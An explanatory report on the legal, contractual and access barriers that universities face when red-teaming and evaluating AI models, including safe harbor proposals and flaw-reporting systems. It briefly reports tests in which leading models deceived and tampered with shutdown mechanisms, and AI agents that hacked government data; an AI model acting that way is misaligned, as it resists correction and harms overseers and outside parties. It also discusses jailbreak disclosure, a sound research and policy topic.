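# Legal and Institutional Barriers to AI Safety Evaluations Run by Universities

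## What a university evaluation of an AI model has to pass through

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. Evaluations are run by the companies that build the models, government institutes, non-profit organisations and universities. University researchers hold contests in which outsiders attack AI models, test commercial models themselves, and keep public scoreboards. Before they start, and often during the work, they have to deal with liability law, AI companies' terms of use, export controls, the conditions on research money and ethics review.

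Much of the testing is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The method draws on computer security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) observes that most people who can do it at scale work for the AI companies.

A model's provider is the company that offers it and sets the terms for using it. Testers normally reach the model through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets their software send the model requests and receive its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes this as black-box access, meaning that the tester sees the model's outputs but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its intermediate computations. Most outside evaluators have only black-box access. Developers who grant more usually do so under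 a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. They must also be able to repeat their tests and continue the work over time. A university group that is free to publish may therefore still not meet this definition if the provider can close the account the group depends on.

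### Contests, audits and platforms

Academics run three kinds of evaluations. One is the contest, in which organisers invite outsiders to attack models or build tests for them, usually for prizes. By January 2026, more than 1,300 teams had joined the AgentX–AgentBeats contest at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the research centre that hosts the contest.

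In an audit, in the loose sense used here, researchers test a model themselves and publish what they find. For example, in April 2026 Berkeley RDI reported tests in which leading models, given a simple task, took actions such as deception and tampering with shutdown mechanisms. Brundage and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims. The audits they want for leading AI companies would rely on non-public information, which few university teams see.

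A platform is an ongoing service where people submit models or AI agents and compare their scores. AgentBeats, the platform behind the Berkeley contest, has public leaderboards, and the contest's organisers at Berkeley RDI have used it to test agent safety and cybersecurity. Unlike a contest, which ends on a known date, a platform needs its accounts, staff and money for as long as it stays open, and a provider may change its terms during that time.

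### Why the university carries the risk

The university is the legal body behind an evaluation, even when a professor thinks it up. Under the University of Louisville's *University Contract Review and Approval and Signature Authority* (2024), every contract that binds the university must be in the university's name, not that of a staff member or department. Louisville's contracts include online terms of use that a person accepts by ticking a box. The University of Minnesota's *Entering Into Contracts* also counts such terms as contracts, even when no money changes hands, if they place obligations on the university. A Minnesota researcher who ticks the box without authority does not bind the university, and may face personal liability or discipline.

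Grants normally go to the institution as well, and one event can have several funders. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) acknowledges a European Union grant, a German ministry grant and prize money from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The university also employs the people who do the work, and their actions can put it in breach of the law. The University of Minnesota's *Export Controls* policy therefore forbids faculty, staff and students from causing the university to break export law.

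### An invented contest

In this invented example, a computer science group at an American state university plans a red-teaming contest with cash prizes, in which 500 entrants from 30 countries will attack four commercial models through the organisers' accounts. In one category, biology, entrants try to get the models to give dangerous help with pathogens. A company that sells one of the four models sponsors the contest, and the organisers plan to write a paper about it. The rules that apply to the contest are real, but they come from several universities, and no single campus has all of them in this form. Universities also divide the work differently. Colorado State has one office for both export control and research security, while Louisville may refer export questions to its office for conflicts of interest.

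The organisers begin with the contracts office, because they need accounts with four providers. Employees generally have no authority to accept terms for the university, as UC Davis' *Online Buying Terms & Conditions* guidance states, so somebody in the office has to read the terms and send them to a person who does. The office asks what the accounts will cost, what data will pass through them and whether the terms allow the planned use. At the University of Missouri System, departments must send such terms to campus IT before anyone accepts them. The terms don't need review by the lawyers or the insurance office if the contract costs under $25,000, needs no signature, involves only the two lowest classes of sensitive data, has IT's approval and is catalogued for later inspection. None of those conditions concerns what the terms forbid a tester to do, which is the main question for a contest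 built on attacking models. The contest loses any model whose terms the office doesn't approve, and an entrant who breaks an approved provider's rules does so on the university's account.

General counsel, the university's lawyers, read the same terms with an eye to indemnity. An indemnity clause obliges one party to cover the other's losses, typically when an outsider brings a claim. Suppose an entrant coaxes private details about a living person out of a model, the contest site displays them, and that person sues the provider. Under a broad enough clause the university would pay the provider's damages, and perhaps its lawyers. Some state universities cannot agree to this. The University of Illinois' *Contractual Liability & Indemnity* guidance cites a state law that bars the university from taking on contingent liabilities beyond the money it already holds for them. Arizona State University's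 *Indemnification, Insurance & Choice of Laws* guidance warns staff that the clause may appear under another name, for instance as a promise that the university "warrants" something. Arizona State must also delete any term that applies another state's law or submits it to another state's courts. Counsel can insist on the deletion but cannot make a provider accept it, and if the provider refuses, the contest goes ahead with three models. (Private universities are not bound by statutes of this sort and have more room to agree.)

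The sponsor's money needs its own contract, a sponsored research agreement, which sets out what the sponsor is paying for and what it gets in return, including any limits on publication. The contracts office, or a separate office for sponsored projects, checks whether the company may see the paper before it appears, who bears the liability and how the company may use the university's name. Under Minnesota State Mankato's *Externally Funded Contracts* guidance, which gives a fair idea of a university's opening position, the sponsor indemnifies the university, the university cannot legally indemnify the sponsor, and the sponsor needs the university's written agreement to use its name in publicity. The office can turn the money down. In the invented case, it would also have to consider that the sponsor is paying for a test of its own product, which directly affects whether the evaluation is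 independent.

The ethics board reviews research on people. In the United States this is the institutional review board, or IRB; other countries have research ethics committees. If the paper reports only which attacks worked on which model, the board may decide that there is nothing for it to review. If the organisers also want to know how the entrants worked, the entrants may become research subjects, and the board will ask what they have been told, what the organisers will record and how they will store it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour security contest on one campus whose organisers wanted to study how people used AI assistance. They obtained IRB approval, recruited 41 of the competitors, took each through a five-minute consent process and paid each $10. The board can block the research on entrants. The invented contest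 could probably still run without that research, but the paper would report less.

The export control office gets involved because the project spans 30 countries. American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, and it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". Much university work avoids most of these controls through the fundamental research exclusion, which covers research intended for open publication. The exclusion does not cover sanctions, so a cash prize to a person under sanctions is a problem even if the organisers publish openly. The office asks where the entrants live, what software or data they will receive and who will be paid. It can exclude people or countries, or hold the project until the government grants a licence.

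Contest rules show the effects of this review, sometimes in clumsy wording. The *Official Competition Rules* of the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 AI contest (not a safety one) organised by three American universities and Google DeepMind, deny prizes to anyone living in a country "subject to U.S. export‑control regulations". The organisers presumably meant sanctioned countries, but those regulations cover exports to nearly every country in some form, so the rule as written would deny prizes to most of the world.

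Research security overlaps with export control but also covers secrecy and foreign involvement. Colorado State University's *Appendix 1 Proposal and Award Checklist* (2019) requires a review of any agreement that gives a sponsor approval over publication, restricts foreign nationals, sends technology or software abroad, or points to a military use. If the reviewers decide that the project needs an export licence or a technology control plan (a document on who may handle restricted material, and how), the project cannot begin without it, which is a more complete block than any other office in this account can impose.

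Open publication brings the contest within the fundamental research exclusion, but in the biology category it could mean releasing a dataset of successful attacks on a model's biological safeguards, which could help someone who means harm. The UK AI Security Institute passes on advice from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive biological data and the details of successful attacks. The organisers could follow that advice voluntarily, but if the sponsor required the same cuts, they would be a publication restriction and would trigger the review that Colorado State requires.

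The risk or insurance office asks what could go wrong and who would pay. Louisville's counsel may send it any contract that demands particular coverage or adds the other party to the university's insurance. Arizona State can generally offer only the state's self-insurance scheme, so its staff try to delete such demands, and a sponsor that insists on them may not get a contract. Prizes raise tax questions, which at Louisville go to the controller. DARPA, the US military's research agency, warns foreign entrants to one of its challenges that their winnings are subject to US and local tax rules, and the PokéAgent organisers give winners 14 days to return their tax and eligibility forms. Because only winners create this work, a winning team of ten people in six countries might be more of a burden than 500 entrants.

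These reviews rarely follow a simple sequence. At Louisville, a dean or division head first endorses the contract, counsel reads it and may refer it to insurance, privacy, finance, export or tax staff, and an authorised person signs last. A late objection can reopen earlier work. For example, if the export office excludes two countries, the contest rules change, and the recruitment text that the ethics board has already approved may have to change too. Universities do sometimes reduce the number of reviews. In March 2026, Minnesota exempted more low-risk purchases from legal review after finding that its lawyers were reading many contracts for cheap, low-risk purchases.

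### The same work outside a university

A researcher working alone with a personal account faces almost none of this. Louisville's policy does not apply to agreements that people make in an individual capacity, so a lecturer who opens and pays for an API account at home needs only their own signature to test a model. Export and privacy law still apply, however, and the university has no obvious duty to defend a contract it never signed. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, and a person alone has to weigh that risk without counsel or insurance. When such fear leads researchers to drop, narrow or shelve a test, lawyers call it a chilling effect. One proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise or rule that protects research from legal action or account suspension if it meets stated conditions.

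Like universities, non-profit and company evaluators sign contracts in their own names, but they commonly have no standing offices of this kind to satisfy first. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, for a prize pool sponsored by the company Scale AI, cover in a few lines matters that would occupy several offices on a campus: teams under sanctions cannot receive awards, winners are responsible for their own taxes and for checking that the prize is legal where they live, and the organisers disclaim liability to entrants. The company Learn Prompting launched a red-teaming contest sponsored by OpenAI, with a $50,000 prize pool for a category that included biological, chemical and nuclear dangers.

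Other organisers have kept the design simple. In autumn 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a contest with the US standards agency NIST, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Entry was open only to US residents aged 18 or over, and the tasks were mild, such as getting a film guide to give away plots. The organisers therefore didn't have to pay prizes into sanctioned countries or decide how to handle instructions for making a pathogen.

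Evaluators who want more than ordinary API access must negotiate with the developer, whether or not they work at a university. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract settle access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence and legal protection, including a safe harbor. Developers have most of the bargaining power. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. State legislatures have started to give outside evaluators formal standing. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers, though it does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large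 developers to have yearly third-party audits from 2028.

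## The case for legal protection of outside testers

Social media researchers asked for a safe harbour before AI researchers did. In 2018 the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and academics could collect data automatically and open accounts for research. Facebook considered the request for months and refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones. In 2022 the institute published a draft law that would give such projects a defence in court.

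Two years later, 23 authors, most of them at American universities, applied the idea to AI. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies should promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to close the testers' accounts. Later proposals, many by the same people, build on that paper.

### What the authors found

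Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They recorded what access each company gave researchers, what legal protection it offered them, and what happened when it decided a user had broken the rules.

None of the seven companies clearly protected all good-faith safety research. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the paper describes the scope of that phrase as unclear. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its model if testers reported harmful outputs immediately, but made no explicit legal promise. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an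 appeals process for users they had penalized.

Companies have changed their policies since early 2024, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful outputs still violates developers' usage policies.

There is less evidence on what happened to researchers. The 2024 paper reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. It does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors, who found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars, and its bans on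 credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

The rest of the evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to test a model first, then copied what those people had done without being penalised. Some chose milder attacks, for example on text rather than images, or showed their findings only to a few close contacts. People without friends at a company might hear nothing back from its researcher access programme.

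The paper describes this sample as imperfect because it leaves out people whom the risk deterred entirely. That omission probably makes the chilling effect look smaller than it was. However, the paper also reports that companies' enforcement, OpenAI's in particular, was often lax. It shows that suspensions happened and that some researchers feared them, but it does not estimate how much research was lost.

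### The two promises and the duties that go with them

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company commits not to threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. It agrees to treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and not to bring claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections. It also waives any of its terms that would forbid the research.

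Under the proposed text, if a third party sues a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The text does not promise to pay anyone's losses, although the paper and its accompanying open letter both speak of "indemnifying" research. A university sued by a third party would therefore get a supportive statement but still have to pay its own legal costs. A company also cannot waive criminal law. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose, and for such cases the paper calls for clear government guidelines and, where appropriate, a statutory safe harbor.

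The technical safe harbor deals with account closures, which can end a project without any lawsuit. A company that adopts it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and not to limit research because it might hurt the company's interests. The company also promises independent review of applications for access, an appeals process, and the return of accounts it closed wrongly.

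One proposal is for companies to let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers get access. Each body would have its own traceable API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them.

One way to protect outside testers is to have them register with the company in advance, stating who they are, where they work, which forbidden topics they will test and when. The company can suspend any unregistered account that its systems flag. If a flagged account is registered, the company checks that it belongs to a recognised research institution, that the violations match the plan, and that the researcher has kept to the disclosure rules. A company that still has doubts can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's supervisor. It may also ask the head of department whether the university stands by the work. The researcher can appeal the suspension, ideally to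 an independent reviewer who decides within a set time, such as 30 days.

In return, researchers accept these duties:

- They test only the systems that the company has declared open to testing.
- They report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal.
- They do not invade privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users.
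- They do not go looking for other people's data. If they come across some, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

Both versions of the technical safe harbor would give universities more work. The first would also expose them to more risk, which a state university barred from taking on open-ended liabilities might be unable to accept.

### The open letter and the argument behind it

An open letter accompanied the paper's release in March 2024. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two demands: a legal safe harbor, and independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications so that companies would not select their own evaluators. More than 350 researchers and advocates eventually signed. According to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*, the signatories called the demands "simple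 policy changes". That description fits the safe harbor, which a company could create by adding a few paragraphs to its terms, but independent review needs reviewers, money and agreement on who counts as a researcher.

The argument for protecting outside testers starts with what they have found. Longpre and colleagues list discoveries that include attacks on GPT-4 in languages with little training data, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the company's own customisation service. These examples show that outsiders can find serious problems using ordinary access. They don't show that in-house teams had missed the same flaws, since companies publish little about their internal tests.

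Outside testers do what AI developers' terms of service forbid. To learn whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, and a rule against asking applies to researchers as well as criminals. The rule probably deters researchers more, because criminals have little reason to care about breach of contract, while universities have contracts offices that review the terms.

Companies can make exceptions through access programmes and invitations to test models before release. The objection is that this lets companies choose their own critics. Longpre and colleagues quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework."

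Academics publish many attacks on commercial models, apparently without trouble, which a sceptic could cite as evidence that they don't need legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress, replies that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they test, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk given in October 2024, adds that some also worry about their chances of being hired by those companies (Longpre, 2024). The explanation is plausible, but neither the memo nor the talk offers figures to support it.

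A company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise, it can withdraw its protection when the results embarrass it, which is when the researcher most needs that protection. Longpre and colleagues call this limit on the company's role the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

The best-documented example of a company using its terms against academic critics comes from social media. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser add-on that let volunteers share the adverts they saw. According to the Knight Institute, which represents the two researchers, Facebook demanded that they stop and suspended their accounts when they refused. The suspensions also cut off their access to two other Facebook research tools.

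The 2024 paper proposed that companies act voluntarily, but by June of that year three of its authors had appealed to Congress. In their memo, Klyman and colleagues report that several companies had said they would change nothing until the government compelled them. They ask legislators to extend a planned safe harbor for social media research to AI research.

### How far the comparison with software security goes

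Supporters of a safe harbor often point to computer security, where outsiders have looked for flaws in companies' products for decades. Longpre, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), recalls that "software companies didn't want to hear about security bugs either". Many companies now publish rules for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who follow them, often in standard wording from firms such as HackerOne. Some also pay for reports, and Longpre puts Google's payments at more than $12 million a year. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law.

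The comparison with security research is good evidence that companies can tolerate uninvited testing, but it fits AI only in part. The Justice Department's policy covers the search for security flaws, and a chatbot can give a paying customer racist or medically dangerous advice without having a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues therefore had to widen the definition of good-faith research to include any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. That category is much larger and vaguer, and protecting security research does not commit a company to protecting the rest.

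AI flaws can also be harder to document and fix. A model may give a harmful answer only once in fifty attempts, so a useful report has to include how often the problem occurs. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that security-style reporting programmes are therefore the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. But if Google is even partly right, some flaws will still be unfixed after a 90-day wait.

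A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others too. If a researcher reports it to only one company, the others remain vulnerable, but publishing it may help attackers use it against all of them.

### From a promise to a reporting system

The next proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), addressed these differences. Its 34 authors included people affiliated with Google, Microsoft and universities. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A standard report would state which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates and, where relevant, how often it appears. Companies would accept anonymous reports and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company and decide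 how long sensitive details should stay private.

The proposal also words its safe harbor in the researcher's favour. The company should refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the tester broke its rules of engagement. Under the Knight Institute's draft law, by contrast, a researcher sued by a platform would have to show the court that the project had met the law's conditions.

Longpre and Appel distinguish third-party testers, who have no contract with the provider for the work, from in-house teams and contractors. Some university projects are hard to classify this way. A contest that a provider sponsors is closer to contracted work, even if academics design it, and its organisers can negotiate legal protection in the sponsorship agreement. A team that tests the same model without sponsorship has no such agreement and depends on whatever protection the provider promises everyone.

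Part of the reporting system now exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a website where users can prepare one report for many recipients. When it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration version that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

Companies' own reporting channels remain patchy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both required a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks did not require one, and let researchers publish once they had agreed on the timing with the company. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon,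 and received only an automated reply.

The view's most official backing came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that third-party assessment has three strengths that companies cannot match: thousands of people are willing to do it, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. Requiring companies to publish more cannot replace it, because a company can disclose only what it knows. The report therefore supports a safe harbor for outside evaluators, like the one in cybersecurity, but does not endorse a particular bill.

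The California report makes a stronger case for outside testing than the 2024 paper did, because it explains what policymakers would lose without outside testing. It adds little to the evidence that companies suppress such testing, for which it quotes the memo by Klyman and colleagues and cites the open letter. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who worked on the report, also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

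### Would bad actors claim the same protection?

The main objection to legal protection for outside testers is still the reason Facebook gave for refusing in 2018. Someone who wants a model's help to build a weapon could claim to be testing its safeguards, and their requests would look the same as a genuine tester's.

Supporters answer that the protection depends on what people do, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. A person who used the model's answer to hurt someone, or who published a dangerous jailbreak without telling the company, would have broken the rules and could not claim the safe harbor. The company could still sue, and criminal law would still apply. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, because they always come after the conduct in question.

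Judging good faith after the fact works less well for account suspensions. A provider has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are coming in, and a later finding of bad faith cannot undo the release of a dangerous answer. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the hard part of a technical safe harbor, so they propose vetting or registration. Either would stop a casual impostor, but not a malicious member of a respected laboratory or someone who had stolen the laboratory's key.

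Registration also changes who gets protected. The Knight Institute wrote its draft law to cover projects regardless of who ran them, because people without formal credentials do much of the useful work. The registration scheme requires affiliation with a recognised institution. A university team would easily meet that requirement, but Southen, an independent artist and the clearest case of mistreatment in the 2024 paper, would not have.

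Klyman and colleagues overstate the case when they tell Congress that safety testing brings no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who also want better protection for researchers, warn that criminals could use a powerful jailbreak to extract dangerous information if someone published it before the company fixed it. The duty to keep details confidential exists because of that risk. Longpre and colleagues were more careful than Klyman and colleagues. They believed the benefits would outweigh any added misuse, but said the question needed more empirical study.

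A provider could promise legal protection to anyone who follows the rules, at little risk. It could limit the exemption from suspension to registered projects, with closer vetting for subjects such as biology.

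## The case for keeping the checks, and the case that control of access matters more

Many supporters of outside testing still want someone to check the testers. A provider cannot tell from a stream of requests what the sender intends, some results are dangerous to publish, and a test can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Other critics think companies' control of access is a bigger problem than lawsuits. A company that supplies the model, the computing power and the free credits can end a project by withdrawing them, without going to court.

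### What could go wrong when outsiders test a model

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the security case in detail. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from leading AI companies. Google, which has an interest in how outsiders get access to its models, supported the project.

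They list seven risks of letting a third party test a closed model. The tester, or someone who gets in through the tester, could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Sensitive material could leak by accident, someone could steal the tester's login details, and access could continue after the work ends. Any of these could help someone turn the model into a weapon.

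The danger grows with the depth of access. With grey-box access, a tester might see the probabilities behind each word the model produces, or train the model further on new data. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the weights. Hurel and colleagues accept that each increase in access also allows a more rigorous evaluation.

The argument about theft barely applies to most university teams, because they have only black-box access, but the risks to safeguards and login details do apply. In the hypothetical contest, a provider would see thousands of requests for dangerous biological help from one university. It could not tell which entrant sent a request or whether a stranger had stolen the key.

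Some advocates of much deeper outside scrutiny accept part of this case. Brundage and colleagues say that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They would give a safe harbor only to auditors who follow established good practice, and they want it to avoid a "liability gap", presumably a situation in which a test harms someone and nobody is legally responsible. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems for Evaluation*, by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, says government has a role in both helping researchers get access and working out the safeguards. One group that commented to the NTIA wanted access for researchers and auditors "who meet certain conditions".

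The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, is more cautious. It describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's own, for use "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

### Dangerous results and people who get hurt

Evaluators who have no model to sell also keep some results secret. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, withholds hazardous material from its public reports. It decides what is hazardous by using a set of questions that models should refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It may also change or decline an evaluation if the protections against misuse of its tests are too weak. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but its caution is harder to dismiss as commercial self-interest than a developer's.

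Secrecy also protects the test. A model's score means less if developers can train it on the questions, so SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, but then other researchers cannot check them. Government evaluators have not settled how much to publish, according to a UK AI Security Institute summary of their discussions, which describes the question as less difficult when the test measures a harmless ability.

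Contest entrants can be hurt too, since those who try to get abuse or violent instructions from a model have to read its output. If the model reveals a private address, the person harmed may never have heard of the contest. Tests of AI agents, which can act on computer systems, put more outsiders at risk. Kalkar and colleagues mention 2026 breaches in which AI agents hacked into government data and leaked information about users. A university platform that gives agents internet access needs a way to keep them out of other people's systems.

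Researchers at a reputable university can still behave badly. At the University of Zurich, for example, researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to test whether they changed people's minds, without telling the forum's users. A registration scheme that required only that applicants belong to a recognised institution would have let them through.

The security case rests largely on potential harms. Hurel and colleagues rated the severity of each risk with help from workshop participants, and they call the ratings indicative. They also report that access policies differ greatly between the large AI companies, some of which allow outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. If security alone explained the restrictions, companies with similar models would probably have more similar rules. Hurel and colleagues suggest that perceived risks may be stifling outside evaluation, so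 they propose common standards.

Many of the proposed safeguards also give the developer more control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests company-managed devices, escorted access, activity logs and terms for revoking access, but warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend time-limited access. This protects a company against accounts left open by mistake, but also means evaluators need permission to continue.

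### Who controls the test

Adan and colleagues study this dependence on permission. They ask who controls the things an evaluation needs, including computing power, data, money and the model itself. The four dimensions of their framework are power, access, adequacy and independence.

They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how, including which harms count, how to score the answers and how to state the findings. A team that contributes questions or translations to someone else's test has only a small share of this authority. Infrastructure authority means controlling computing power, data, funding and model access, and setting the terms on which others may use them. A professor can have full design authority over an audit and still need a company's API to run it.

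Access covers who is eligible to use these resources, in which countries, for how long and with what limits on publication. It also matters whether the evaluators run the model themselves or work on answers somebody else collected.

Adequacy depends on technical factors, such as whether there is enough computing power to repeat a test, and on whether the test suits the place where people will use the model. A safety test translated from English, for instance, may miss the kinds of fraud common in Kenya.

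Independence in this framework depends on the other three. It requires that evaluators control their methods and what they publish, and also that they can choose a model without the provider's approval and attack it without risking their own access.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa, dating from late 2022 to the end of 2025. They searched more than 200 sources and examined 47 closely to find them. Three researchers coded every project separately from public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. These are their results, grouped by who held each kind of authority:

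| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Kenya's part in a joint government test of language safety | None |
| Outside Africa | Outside Africa | A Georgia Tech study of medical AI; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Not assessed |
| Shared | Outside Africa | Kenya's part in a joint government test of AI agents | Minimal |
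| African-led | Outside Africa | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages | Partial |
| African-led | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Only over their own analysis |
| African-led | Partial | Lelapa AI's tests of its own language model | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti's work on the sentiment of tweets | High |

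African teams that led the design but lacked full control of the infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. In Uhura, for example, the African research community Masakhane translated two English tests into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It designed the project and published the results independently. However, it reached the models through the companies' own services, partly on free credits from OpenAI, and either company could have ended its access. Several authors also worked for OpenAI.

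In SAfriSenti, South African universities had far more control. They collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and used their own computers and paid cloud services. They had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets, which limited the size of the project.

### The same division between governments

To see whether African poverty alone explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that an international network of government AI safety institutes ran in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in each test, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the last one.

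The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises. Canada is a rich country, so national income cannot fully explain who ran the models. The EU's AI Office ran tests in the July exercise but designed no new parts for it.

Kenya's design role grew between February and July. In February it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July it wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and led the analysis. The automated scorers in the July exercise disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice such errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring.

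### How much the coding can prove

The link between infrastructure and independence is partly circular, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without the infrastructure for testing could not score highly. They describe the result as a documented pattern, not a statistical one.

Seven of the 29 records have no documented role because the report on the 2024 exercise names only its three leaders. Public reports also do not show whether Canada wanted to run models and could not, or had agreed to do something else. Two of the joint exercises are counted among the twelve African projects because Kenya took part, so they are not a fully separate test of the theory.

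The researchers seem to have coded credits inconsistently. Their stated rule treats credits from a provider as partial infrastructure authority, and they coded Lelapa, which used Microsoft credits, that way. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench also relied on provider credits, but the researchers coded their infrastructure as external. There may be good reasons for this. For AfroBench, for example, international partners supplied the infrastructure to run the tests. Recoding the three as partial would not change their independence ratings, but it would move them into a different category in the study.

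The more important problem for universities is that neither of the two highly independent projects needed a company's permission to keep going, because Sunbird trained its own speech models and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones. A university that audits a closed commercial model always needs that permission, because the provider can withdraw its account. Under the study's rules, such a university could not hold full infrastructure authority, wherever it was located.

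The framework also leaves out legal protection for auditors, which Adan and colleagues list as a subject for future work. They never compare access with law, so they do not show that access matters more.

### Renewal, and the law's part in it

A better argument for putting access first comes from the terms of the programmes that gave the African projects credits or other support. Adan and colleagues found that none of these programmes offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and that the commercial ones did not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. A provider's promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts would not by itself help a researcher whose second application it rejects. The safe harbor proposal's call for independent review of applications comes closer to addressing this problem.

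Renewal matters because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, a finding about one version of a model needs a fresh review when the next version appears. They also describe evaluators who received too little information about a model or too little time to test it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give some outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside the companies, and tensions over publication soon followed.

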